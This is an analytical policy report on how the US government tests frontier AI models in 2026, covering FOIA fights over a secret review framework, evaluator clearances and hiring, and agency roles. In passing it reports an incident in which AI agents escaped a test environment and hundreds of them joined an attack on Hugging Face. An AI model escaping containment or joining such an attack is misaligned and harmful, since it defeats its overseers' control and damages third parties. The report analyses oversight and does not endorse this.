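So far, the main legal fight over secrecy has been about the government's own rules. Executive Order 14409 called for a voluntary framework in which developers would give the government up to 30 days of exclusive access to the most capable models, followed by early access for selected "trusted partners". On August 3, 2026, a White House official told reporters that the framework was finished and unclassified, but that the government would not necessarily "broadcast" it.

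On August 7, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that works against authoritarian government, sent FOIA requests to four agencies for the White House AI framework, its legal basis and the names of the participants. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would need more than 20 days because it had limited resources. On September 1, Protect Democracy sued all four agencies and asked the court to make them produce the records by the end of the month. More than two dozen organizations from the left and right also urged the White House to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

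Within two weeks, the Office of Science and Technology Policy released the first records, 132 pages that were nearly all redacted. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the pages revealed little except that the office's director and the US chief technology officer had taken part in the discussions. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four kinds of records.

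On October 30 the government refused to release any of the remaining records. The National Cyber Director's office listed 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and withheld them all in full, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026):

- The framework itself is seven pages long and dated July 31. The government cited national security, the 2015 cybersecurity law and privileges that protect internal advice and presidential communications.
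- A seven-page draft of the executive order, dated May 24, includes discussion of legal authority. The government cited the same privileges.
- Another 28 records, 46 pages in total, are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could get early access to a model. The government cited national security, the 2015 law and commercial confidentiality, because it had drawn up the partner lists from companies' customer lists.

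The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides. Protect Democracy's lawyer had expected the agreement to set a schedule for producing records, but such a schedule would not necessarily stop the government from claiming exemptions. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by November 6.

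The government's case is strongest for the partner lists, since companies normally keep their customers' names confidential. Its case for withholding the framework is weaker, because the 2015 law protects cyber information that companies share with the government, and procedures written by officials don't obviously qualify. Courts also generally don't let agencies treat rules they apply as internal advice, although the privilege for presidential communications can cover final documents.

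The national security claim is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, and the government had already given the framework to AI companies. But with a senior official's approval, an agency can classify a document after someone requests it, and an anonymous comment to reporters may not count as an official disclosure. The judge could settle some of this by reading the seven pages in private.

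### What classification adds

Classification protects a test record more strongly than any of the commercial laws do, because it strictly limits who may read the record and a leak can bring a long prison sentence. FOIA's first exemption also covers properly classified information, whether it came from a company or from the government's own tests.

Officials can't classify a training method just because competitors want it. Executive Order 13526 applies only to information under government control, and it forbids classifying anything to restrain competition or avoid embarrassment. The developer's own copy of its weights therefore normally stays unclassified and gains no extra protection.

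A clearance also doesn't rule out commercial conflicts of interest. A cleared engineer at a cloud company may work for one of the developer's competitors, so the developer still needs a contract that limits what cloud staff may see and do. Classification doesn't stop an agency from using a bad result against the developer, either.

### Should the tests be secret?

The argument for secrecy is that developers mostly give access to unreleased models voluntarily. A company that expected its test results to reach the news or a regulator could offer a less revealing version of the model or refuse to take part. Aviation offers some support for this argument. Since 1976 pilots have reported their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names and publishes many of the reports, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't use the reports to punish them. This has produced a huge collection of safety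 information that regulators would probably not have obtained by threatening pilots. But a developer's identity is much harder to hide than a pilot's, because there are so few developers.

The argument against secrecy is that outsiders can't judge the tests, because they can't tell whether evaluators had enough time, used a version with fewer safeguards or missed an obvious danger. Protect Democracy argued that Congress can't oversee a program whose terms it hasn't seen, and that companies denied early access can't find out why. Its lead lawyer, Deana El-Mallawany, called secrecy "fertile ground for corruption", as Marcus reported. Secrecy can also affect other AI rules. California lawmakers were voting on AI standards without having seen the federal framework, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026).

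Protect Democracy also pointed to OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face hack. About six weeks after the attack, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, another independent evaluation group, published their own analysis of roughly 1,300 agent transcripts and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack. Independent evaluators could learn from these details, but they could not tell whether the government's framework tests for similar behavior.

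Defenders of secrecy could reply that OpenAI chose to publish, and did so after the attack was already public. A company might behave very differently if it could not control the timing, or if the report concerned an unreleased model. This is a fair reason to keep test data and unfixed flaws secret, but a much weaker reason to hide the framework. Seven pages of procedure need not contain any company's secrets, and Protect Democracy did not ask for the classified benchmarks or thresholds.

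The government could publish the rules, the methods that don't give away test questions, and the amount of time evaluators had with each model. It could keep the weights and logs secret and release its main findings after the developer has had time to fix any flaws. Security researchers often wait like this before publishing software vulnerabilities, commonly allowing 90 days for a fix. Cleared auditors from the Government Accountability Office could check the rest, including the secret questions and a sample of graded answers, and tell the public whether the tests were sound.

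## Clearances and hiring for US evaluation staff

A classified test needs people who understand frontier models, know the weapon or attack in question, and hold the right clearance. Few people meet all three conditions. Most engineers at AI companies have never needed a clearance. A warhead designer at Los Alamos has one, but may never have run an AI agent or searched its logs for cheating.

A chemist can learn to use Inspect in a few weeks, and an engineer can get a clearance in several months, but either would need years to learn the other's profession. A testing agency therefore has to build mixed teams, and the clearance process largely determines when a new team can start.

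### How a person gets a clearance

People can't apply for a clearance on their own. A federal agency or a company with a facility clearance has to sponsor them for a job that requires one. The process then has three stages:

1. Initiation: The applicant fills in a long form about past addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts and drug use. The sponsor checks it and submits it with fingerprints.
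2. Investigation: Investigators check official records and, for Top Secret, interview the applicant and people who know them.
3. Adjudication: A trained official weighs the findings and decides whether to trust the person with secrets.

The Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) makes 85% of clearance decisions, according to its *Personnel Vetting* (2025). The table shows how long the whole process takes.

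| Group | Secret | Top Secret | Cases counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole government, January to March 2026 | 85 days | 148 days | Fastest 90% |
| Whole government, April to June 2026 (projected) | 82 days | 146 days | Fastest 90% |
| Defense contractors' staff, 2026 | 197 days | 243 days | All |

The government-wide figures come from the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The council, a group of senior officials who oversee vetting, has set targets of 40 and 75 days. ClearanceJobs reported the contractor figures, which come from DCSA.

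Contractors' waits look much longer partly because their figures include the slowest tenth of cases. The government-wide averages also include many military recruits (ClearanceJobs, *A simple data change could transform the security clearance process*, 2026), and young recruits probably have shorter histories to check. Clearing an AI researcher who has lived in several countries could easily take longer than average. GAO warned in December 2025 that official data on waiting times were not reliable enough for oversight. A testing agency should probably allow five to eight months for a Top Secret clearance.

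For contractors' staff, more than half of the wait for a Top Secret clearance comes after the investigation. Initiation takes 20 days, the investigation 97 and the decision 126, so hiring more investigators would address only part of the delay.

For an engineer who joins the government for two years, a wait of eight months would use up a third of the stay.

About 80% of people in federal vetting can start their jobs before the final decision, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), although only about half of agencies supplied data. They start after a preliminary determination based on the form, fingerprints and a few quick checks. In spring 2026, this determination took an average of 24 days for the group that includes Top Secret jobs. An engineer at CAISSI could then run unclassified tests while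 waiting for a clearance, but would still need an interim or final clearance to work with Secret questions.

### Why clearances are not interchangeable

A Top Secret clearance alone doesn't give access to Restricted Data, and a Q clearance alone doesn't give a Livermore scientist access to an intelligence compartment. The agency that controls the compartment has to agree that the scientist needs the information, and it may require a polygraph.

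Joining an intelligence agency takes nine to twelve months on average, according to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process*. Some agencies add psychological or medical exams, and an existing clearance "may not speed up the process".

Moves within one department are much easier. The Pentagon takes up to about two days to accept someone it has already vetted, but the Performance Accountability Council doesn't yet have comparable figures for the whole government. The Energy Department reports its waiting times separately, according to ClearanceJobs' *Department of Energy Shares FY25 Q2 Security Clearance Processing Metrics*. An engineer who worked on nuclear, cyber and biological tests could need approval from three agencies, so a small center might do better to clear different engineers for different subjects.

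### Foreign citizens

A clearance normally requires US citizenship. So does employment at CAISSI, even for unclassified work, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*. Agencies can give a noncitizen with rare skills a limited authorization, but it goes no higher than Secret and doesn't cover Restricted Data.

These rules exclude many of the people a testbed would want. MacroPolo, a think tank, estimated that 37% of leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in the United States, while 38% had earned theirs in China. A degree is only a rough guide to citizenship. Immigrants who become citizens can get clearances, but investigators look closely at relatives and property abroad, so someone with parents in China might wait much longer or fail the check.

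NIST has also tightened its rules for foreign researchers. Democrats on the House Science Committee questioned the new restrictions in February 2026, according to AIP's *The Week of Feb 23, 2026* (2026). For unclassified tests, the center could still work with universities and companies that employ foreign researchers.

### The center's staff since 2024

In February 2024 the Commerce Department announced Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser, as the center's first director. Elham Tabassi, NIST's chief AI adviser, became chief technology officer. Five more leaders followed that spring, including the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

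Kelly left in February 2025, and layoffs that year affected 73 NIST staff, according to Longterm Wiki, a machine-compiled reference site. The figure appears to cover all of NIST, and the number who worked at the center isn't publicly known.

In April 2026 the center lost its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the department had chosen Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, but then decided against him. Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, wrote to the commerce secretary that many people blamed the administration's hostility toward Anthropic.

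The next director, Chris Fall, had been an Energy Department official in the first Trump administration, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. The department expected to name a successor within weeks but had not done so by November 8. That day, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, described the center as "tiny" and reported departures. Reuters reported that the administration was also planning to move three senior officials to the White House.

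NIST has not announced a headcount, but the budget allows a rough estimate. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that each employee costs about $350,000 a year, including benefits and support. It adds 10% for other overhead and then 18% for contractors and computing, which brings the total to about $454,000 per employee (350,000 × 1.1 × 1.18). At that rate, the center's $10 million appropriation for fiscal 2026 would pay for 22 people. A loan from a government technology fund added about $5 million that year, enough for another 11. The true number could be higher if many staff earn less than IFP assumes or if other organizations pay them.

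If the center had 33 people and none worked in management, each of its six teams would have five or six. According to NIST, none of the teams was hiring at the end of September 2026. The center had earlier advertised in NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* for an AI research scientist to join a "small, high-powered group".

Recruitment could also become harder because the center recently stopped publishing its research, and scientists often need publications to get their next job. The center's duties are also not written into law, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out, so a recruit can't be sure the job will stay the same for two years.

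### Pay and company shares

The top salary on the main federal pay scale in Washington was $195,200 in 2025, according to IFP. Leading AI developers commonly advertised base salaries above $300,000 for research engineers that year, and stock could add far more. Britain's institute has hired strong researchers under a similar pay ceiling, so the gap doesn't make recruitment impossible. But the institute also had steadier leadership in its early years and could hire foreigners.

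Leaving a company for a government job can cost a researcher more than the difference in salary. The researcher normally loses any stock the company has promised but not yet handed over. Because officials can't work on matters in which they have a financial stake, the researcher may also have to sell the stock they already own. The government can let new officials defer the tax on the sale, but shares in a private company can be hard to sell.

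Selling the shares doesn't remove every conflict of interest. Federal ethics rules generally keep new officials away from matters involving a former employer for a year, unless the agency makes an exception. A former Anthropic researcher might spend the first year testing every company's models except Anthropic's, and Anthropic's competitors might object to that. An evaluator who hopes to return to industry has a reason to avoid offending future employers, and must withdraw from matters involving a company while negotiating for a job there.

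### The special hiring authority

Since August 2022, the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* has allowed NIST to hire up to 15 scientists, engineers and other professionals as critical technical experts outside the usual federal hiring and pay rules. Their basic pay can be as high as the Vice President's salary, which was about $290,000 in 2026, almost 50% above the normal ceiling. But the 15 places are for all of NIST, which also needs specialists in fields such as quantum computing, and the authority expires on August 9, 2027.

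Of the two main bills, S. 3952 in the Senate would raise NIST's limit to 30 and extend the authority until December 30, 2035. H.R. 9363 in the House would give the center 15 places of its own, with the same maximum pay, for the five years that the bill's section on the center would be in force. If both became law, the center would have its 15 places and could compete for a share of NIST's 30. If neither becomes law, NIST will have to stop making such appointments in August 2027. The current law doesn't specify whether people NIST has already hired this way would keep their higher pay.

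For now, the center's budget limits hiring more than the cap does. With IFP's allowance for benefits and support, 15 experts at the maximum salary would cost about $7.8 million a year (15 × $290,000 × 1.8), more than half of the roughly $15 million the center had in fiscal 2026. With the $100 million a year that Obernolte proposed, the center could afford many more than 15, and the cap would start to limit hiring.

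The Energy Department has a similar authority with more positions and lower pay. It can appoint up to 60 experts at salaries up to Level II of the federal executive scale (about $228,000 in 2026), plus some extra payments, according to the U.S. Code's *Special hiring authority for scientific, engineering, and project management personnel*. The weapons laboratories don't need these positions for their own scientists, because contractors employ those scientists.

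In 2019, NIST expanded its direct-hire authority for senior scientific and engineering jobs that it had marked as a "critical shortage", according to ExecutiveGov (2019). Direct hiring lets an agency hire faster by skipping some steps of the normal competition, but it doesn't raise pay or shorten the wait for a clearance.

### Clearing company staff

The people who know a model best work for its developer. If some of them had clearances, they could help install the model on a classified system and find out why it was performing badly. After the test, they could see exactly which answers had worried the evaluators, instead of working from a vague description of the problem. A developer with a facility clearance, such as the one Anthropic obtained, can sponsor its own staff for clearances.

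But these employees would be helping to judge a product their income depends on. Someone who had seen the secret questions could also help the company train its next model to do well or badly on them, perhaps without meaning to. An agency could limit company staff to installation and repairs during the test and let government experts do all the grading. It could show the company a question the model had failed only when the agency was ready to stop using that question.

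### Fellows and loans

Fellowships bring in specialists temporarily, sometimes at another organization's expense. The center's Applied Systems team, for example, takes part in a National Academies research associateship program. H.R. 9363 would require an annual report on the center's staffing gaps, with recommendations on fellowships and temporary transfers.

The main conflict of interest concerns who pays the fellow. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that an adviser in the Biden White House used a little-known law to bring in staff who later pushed for policies that Anthropic supported. The adviser and the staff had ties to a nonprofit that a major Anthropic investor had funded, which some critics called a conflict of interest. Such ties don't prove that anyone acted for the company, but they would give a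 developer with a bad test result an easy way to attack the evaluators.

Before a "temporary fellow" did AI work under S. 3952, the fellow and the head of the agency would have to sign a statement that the fellow would not perform inherently governmental functions. These are tasks that only officials may do, such as setting policy. The agency's inspector general would check each year how many fellows there were, what they did and who paid them. A fellow could probably grade answers on a written scale, but an official would have to decide what the government should do about a dangerous model.

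The bill defines "temporary fellow" as anyone who works for an agency but isn't a federal employee, which seems to include the scientists at the weapons laboratories. If so, the energy secretary, or someone acting for the secretary, would have to sign a statement for each Livermore chemist who helped with a test under the act. A narrower definition would avoid this paperwork, and the audits could still cover fellows whose pay comes from outside.

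Scientists on loan from these laboratories may already have Q clearances and weapons expertise. But the laboratories need them for warhead programs, so lending them to the center leaves gaps in those programs. IFP calls loans and temporary transfers "piecemeal solutions" that could not support even a limited version of the center.

The laboratories also have ties to AI developers, as Los Alamos does to OpenAI. Even a Los Alamos scientist who owns no OpenAI shares works for a laboratory that has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. The center could ask another laboratory to grade OpenAI's models, after checking which developers that laboratory works with.

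### Contractors

A specialist contractor can pay market salaries and may already have cleared staff. Like the laboratories, it can provide a whole team, so the center does not have to find an engineer, a biologist and a security officer separately. Contracting is faster than hiring but not necessarily cheaper, because the government would pay those salaries through the contract.

Many of these companies, including Irregular and Scale, have developers as customers or part owners. A contractor might hesitate to criticize a customer, or might use what it learned in a government test to sell advice to that customer. Federal purchasing rules require officials to look for such conflicts and avoid or reduce them. The center could bar contractors from testing their customers' models, but this might leave few experienced companies to choose from.

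### Splitting the test

An agency needs far fewer cleared engineers if it separates the secret part of a test from the rest. Engineers without clearances can write the software, set up the agent's tools and use public questions to find and fix mistakes. One or two cleared engineers then install the finished package on the classified system, where cleared chemists add the secret questions and grade the answers. A team of ten might need only four people with clearances. IFP expects the center to develop tests on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons with other agencies that already have the experts.

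This works less well when something goes wrong. If the model does unexpectedly badly on the secret questions, the people who wrote the software can't look at the logs, so a cleared engineer has to reproduce the fault with a harmless question. That could take days of a short testing window.

A split test also depends heavily on the few people who see the secret part. If the same chemists write the questions and grade the answers, a mistake may go unnoticed. The chemists may also work for an agency that wants to use the model, or one whose budget grows when a threat looks serious. A cleared expert from another agency could grade a sample of the answers without seeing the first scores. The team of ten would then need a fifth cleared person, but only for a few days per test.

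## How federal agencies divided the work by December 2026

No single federal agency has both the agreements with developers and the cleared experts for every kind of test. The center at NIST deals with the developers, and the Energy Department controls nuclear secrets. The National Security Agency (NSA), a Pentagon agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects classified government networks, knows the most about hacking. President Biden made the center the coordinator in 2024. President Trump's June 2026 order gave the NSA the deciding role in cyber tests and did not cover most other subjects.

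### The TRAINS Taskforce

On November 20, 2024, the center launched the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chairs. Each member lends expertise, technical infrastructure and other resources, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. NIST didn't specify who would bring what, but the founding members' other work gives a good idea:

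- The Defense Department, including the NSA and the Pentagon's chief AI office, knows about cyberattacks and conventional weapons.
- The Energy Department and ten of its laboratories have nuclear experts and large computers.
- The Department of Homeland Security has biodefense scientists. It also includes the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian agencies, power grids and hospitals.
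- The National Institutes of Health has biologists and physicians.

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), one of the ten laboratories, named a research psychologist and the leader of its generative AI work as its two representatives, according to PNNL (2024). If other members did much the same, the taskforce is a network of specialists with other jobs rather than a standing team.

NIST has not published the taskforce's procedures, but the October 2024 national security memorandum required other agencies to share their evaluations much as NNSA had to. Each agency would run its own classified tests and send the results to the center within 30 days, and the center would handle contact with the developer.

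By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than 10 agencies. A month later Trump rescinded the memorandum that required agencies to share results within 30 days. Agencies can still share them voluntarily, but a busy agency now has less reason to do so.

### Testing roles in 2024 and 2025

The White House memorandum assigned the center unclassified tests of cyber, biological and chemical risks, and of models' ability to act on their own. It left nuclear risks to the Energy Department. The NSA had 120 days, until February 2025, to develop classified cyber tests through its AI Security Center.

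The memorandum called for more preparation for classified tests in biology and chemistry. The Energy Department, Homeland Security and the center had 210 days to write a roadmap, and the Energy Department had 270 days to start a pilot project with suitable facilities. The roadmap had to address how to keep others from mistaking the tests for weapons development, a concern because the United States has signed treaties banning biological and chemical weapons. The public record doesn't show whether the pilot started.

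Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 kept the center in the lead and called for it to evaluate national security risks together with developers, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had also told the center to run unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks and to lead evaluations of American and adversary AI systems, according to the House Science Committee (2026).

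By spring 2026, spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should evaluate models, according to a Washington Post report cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). In late April, the NSA and the center could use Anthropic's Mythos Preview but CISA could not, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026).

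### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through CISA) 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and to design a voluntary framework for developers. A model whose abilities pass a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", according to the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

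The order reserves the "determination" for the NSA's director, who must consult several officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA. It isn't entirely clear whether the director sets the threshold or decides if a particular model passes it. Critics have generally assumed that the director does both. NIST's director has a say in designing the process, but is not among the officials the NSA's director must consult about the determination.

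Under the framework, developers can do three things:

- They can ask the government whether a model still in development would be covered.
- They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". The terms must cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and the risk of misuse by insiders.
- They can help the government choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

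The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, though news reports often describe them as a period before public release. If partners have the model for two weeks before the public launch, the government could start its tests as much as 44 days before that launch. Because the period is "up to" 30 days, a developer could offer three days and still take part.

The order states that nothing in section 3 authorizes a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement. It appropriates no money, so agencies must carry it out with the funds they have. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the order leaves unclear which resources the benchmarking requires.

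Developers can't refuse the label, even if they decline to provide access. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technology, pointed out that companies can neither see nor contest the benchmark (Breaking Defense, 2026). The NSA needs a developer's help to test an unreleased model, but it can test a released one through an ordinary account. It shares its assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company might not learn its model's score.

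The label carries no direct legal penalty under the order, but the government has pressured developers in other ways. On June 26, two weeks after the export directive against Anthropic, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration approved a broad launch about 12 days later. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together make the program voluntary in name only.

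According to a legal analysis in Just Security, courts would quickly block a licensing system because the order invokes no statute that could support one. This is probably right about a formal permit. But the argument gives companies less protection against export controls, which rest on a separate law, or against a request they are afraid to refuse.

### What is known of the August framework

The administration finished the framework by its August 1 deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

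On August 4, representatives of more than ten companies met with the National Cyber Director's office. They were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle details, according to 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report from a Chinese business news outlet. Officials told the companies the tests would not cover open-weight models for now. The same day, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told a security conference that the administration wanted the world to adopt American open-source AI, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026).

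Excluding open-weight models is hard to justify on security grounds, because testing before release matters most for a model that nobody can recall. The exclusion may matter less in practice, since the best open-weight models are some months behind closed ones on cyber tasks and the NSA would often have seen similar abilities already.

The White House did not announce when testing would start (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). At the end of August, NSA Deputy Director Tim Kosiba said the agency wanted access to "all" models but didn't identify the participating companies (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). In mid-October, it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing them with foreign governments (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

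The records withheld in the Protect Democracy lawsuit included messages to companies about their trusted partners, so at least part of the program was running by the end of October. As far as is publicly known, the government had still not published the framework by early December.

The secrecy puts smaller developers at a disadvantage. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) points out that only big companies have read the rules. A smaller developer can't plan a release around a review whose terms it hasn't seen.

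### The center and the White House

The center lost influence in the same months. Days after Trump signed the order, news outlets reported that the center had been told to stop publishing its model assessments. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, discussed those reports alongside the NSA's new role in his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026). If the center had kept publishing, outsiders could have compared its cyber results with the NSA's decisions, at least for models both had tested.

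In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, Reuters reported, citing The Information. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center, according to a Commerce official. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. That month Trump also made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his "AI czar" to coordinate AI policy across the government.

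By November 8, officials at the center had been asked to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press in the report carried by ABC News. Critics feared that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought closer ties to the president might bring the center more attention and money. Both could happen, since a center that depends on the president's support for its budget has good reason not to embarrass him.

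The White House didn't answer the AP's specific questions about the center. It said that Trump had formally established a Super Intelligence Force and had asked his outside science advisers for a report on risks, but neither step gives any agency a test to run.

### What the NSA already had

The NSA needed fewer new parts for a testbed than any other agency would have, because it already had accredited buildings, classified networks and cleared staff whose job is to break into foreign computers. It also knew about software flaws that vendors had not yet found and methods that foreign hackers use. A test based on this knowledge can measure things that a public hacking challenge can't, but it has to remain secret because it would show adversaries what the agency can detect.

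The NSA's AI Security Center had existed since 2023. If the agency met the 2024 memorandum's deadline, it had been able to run classified cyber tests for more than a year by the time Trump signed his order. Axios reported that the NSA was already using Mythos, even though the Pentagon, its parent department, had blacklisted Anthropic. This head start helps explain how the White House could set a 60-day deadline without providing money.

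The threshold and the framework were new, and the NSA still has to borrow unreleased models from their developers. If models keep improving at the rate the British institute measured on cyber tasks, a threshold that only the best model passes in December 2026 could cover most new frontier models a year later. The NSA would then have to raise the threshold or test many more models.

### What the arrangement leaves out

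The order measures cyber ability and nothing else. The table shows who tests each subject, as far as public documents reveal.

| Subject | Unclassified tests | Classified tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | The center | NSA, under the June 2026 order |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Energy Department | Energy Department, though no public presidential order now requires it |
| Biology and chemistry | The center | No agency publicly assigned since June 2026 |
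| Loss of control | The center under the 2024 memorandum, unclear since | No agency publicly assigned |

Biology is probably the most serious gap. A model trained on DNA sequences could be dangerous and still be useless for hacking, so it would never become a covered frontier model. The center could test it under a voluntary agreement, but only with unclassified questions. The Energy Department and the biodefense laboratories could write classified questions, but no public order requires them to.

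The gap is smaller for general models, because one that is unusually good at hacking is often good at biology and chemistry too. The order doesn't limit what the government may test during the 30 days, so the center's specialists could use the same access for questions about pathogens. But a developer could rule this out, because the order lets it set conditions on how the government uses its model.

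Loss of control means an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they can't stop it. Hacking ability is part of this danger, because a model that can't break into computers will have trouble escaping from one. The Hugging Face attack, for example, began with an escape from a test environment. But a benchmark for hacking skill doesn't measure how likely a model is to misuse that skill, and two models with the same score might differ in whether they stay within their instructions.

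For this problem, the administration has relied mainly on the companies. ABC News reported that in September Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and that the administration had not explained how it would monitor them. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) also criticized the order for ignoring privacy and civil liberties, even though the order gives a spy agency early access to models trained on vast amounts of personal data.

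### Setting the standard and applying it

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold for extra review and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the access to catch a mistake. If the threshold is too low, developers and the government waste weeks on harmless models. If it is too high, a dangerous model could reach the public without the extra review.

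The lack of outside checks is a bigger problem than the combination of the two jobs, which is not unusual. The Federal Aviation Administration writes safety rules for aircraft and certifies that new designs meet them, but it publishes its rules, and a manufacturer can challenge its decisions in court. The NSA's threshold is secret, and the order gives companies no right they could enforce against the government. Hickok noted that the order also requires no unclassified report to Congress and gives the Government Accountability Office no role.

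The NSA also has its own reason to set the threshold low. Each designation can give it up to 30 days with a model before nearly anyone else has it, and its deputy director has said he wants access to them all. A model that finds software flaws helps the NSA's defenders warn companies and helps its hackers break into foreign networks. The agreements on how the NSA may use the models could limit this benefit if they allowed only testing, but they aren't public.

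NIST could instead set the standard and the NSA apply it. NIST has the measurement experience, though it lacks the NSA's secret knowledge of software flaws. The center's move toward the White House makes this arrangement less attractive. Cairncross advises the NSA on its determinations, so if he also helps run the center, the center would not be a fully independent check on those determinations.

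### Research centers as assessors

The federation proposes that the Pentagon use federally funded research and development centers as outside assessors. These are private organizations, often run by universities or nonprofits, that do long-term research for a government sponsor. The three weapons laboratories are such centers. The federation names four others with experience in AI and cybersecurity: a center run by the nonprofit MITRE, one at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.

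Under the proposal, the centers would assess models, but cleared officials would still make the final decision, as they do when they approve cloud services. NIST would also publish criteria for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and CISA. Publishing them could be done without revealing anything about the threshold, and would make it harder for the government to reward a political ally with early access.

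The four centers already have secure buildings, technical staff and Pentagon contracts, and their agreements restrict outside work. Unlike many commercial testers, they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess, but they do depend on the Pentagon. The center at the Institute for Defense Analyses works mainly for the NSA, so it would be a poor choice to check the NSA's work. The NSA would also control which assessors could see its most sensitive questions.

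The federation acknowledges that assessors would add time and cost, but considers this manageable. The added time is the harder problem, because if the NSA needed 15 days to test a model and the assessors then repeated everything, the two rounds of testing would take all 30 days, leaving no time for officials to decide or for the developer to fix anything. Assessors could work alongside the NSA, but they would need their own servers and a second secure copy of the model or account.

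The Pentagon would have more trouble finding skilled people than money. Congress has long capped the amount of staff time it can buy from these centers, so work on AI models could displace other defense research. The Institute for Progress estimates $454,000 per person, which means ten assessors would cost about $4.5 million a year. That is nearly half of the Commerce center's regular budget but very little for the Pentagon.

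In a less demanding version, assessors would check the benchmark itself once or twice a year, between releases, for broken tasks, grading mistakes and a threshold that no longer fits current models. For each new model, they would review only a sample of the logs, perhaps 400 of 4,000 runs, while the NSA was still testing. This would catch many technical errors without using much of the 30 days. It would do little to help a company that disputes its designation, because the assessors' report would probably be classified too.
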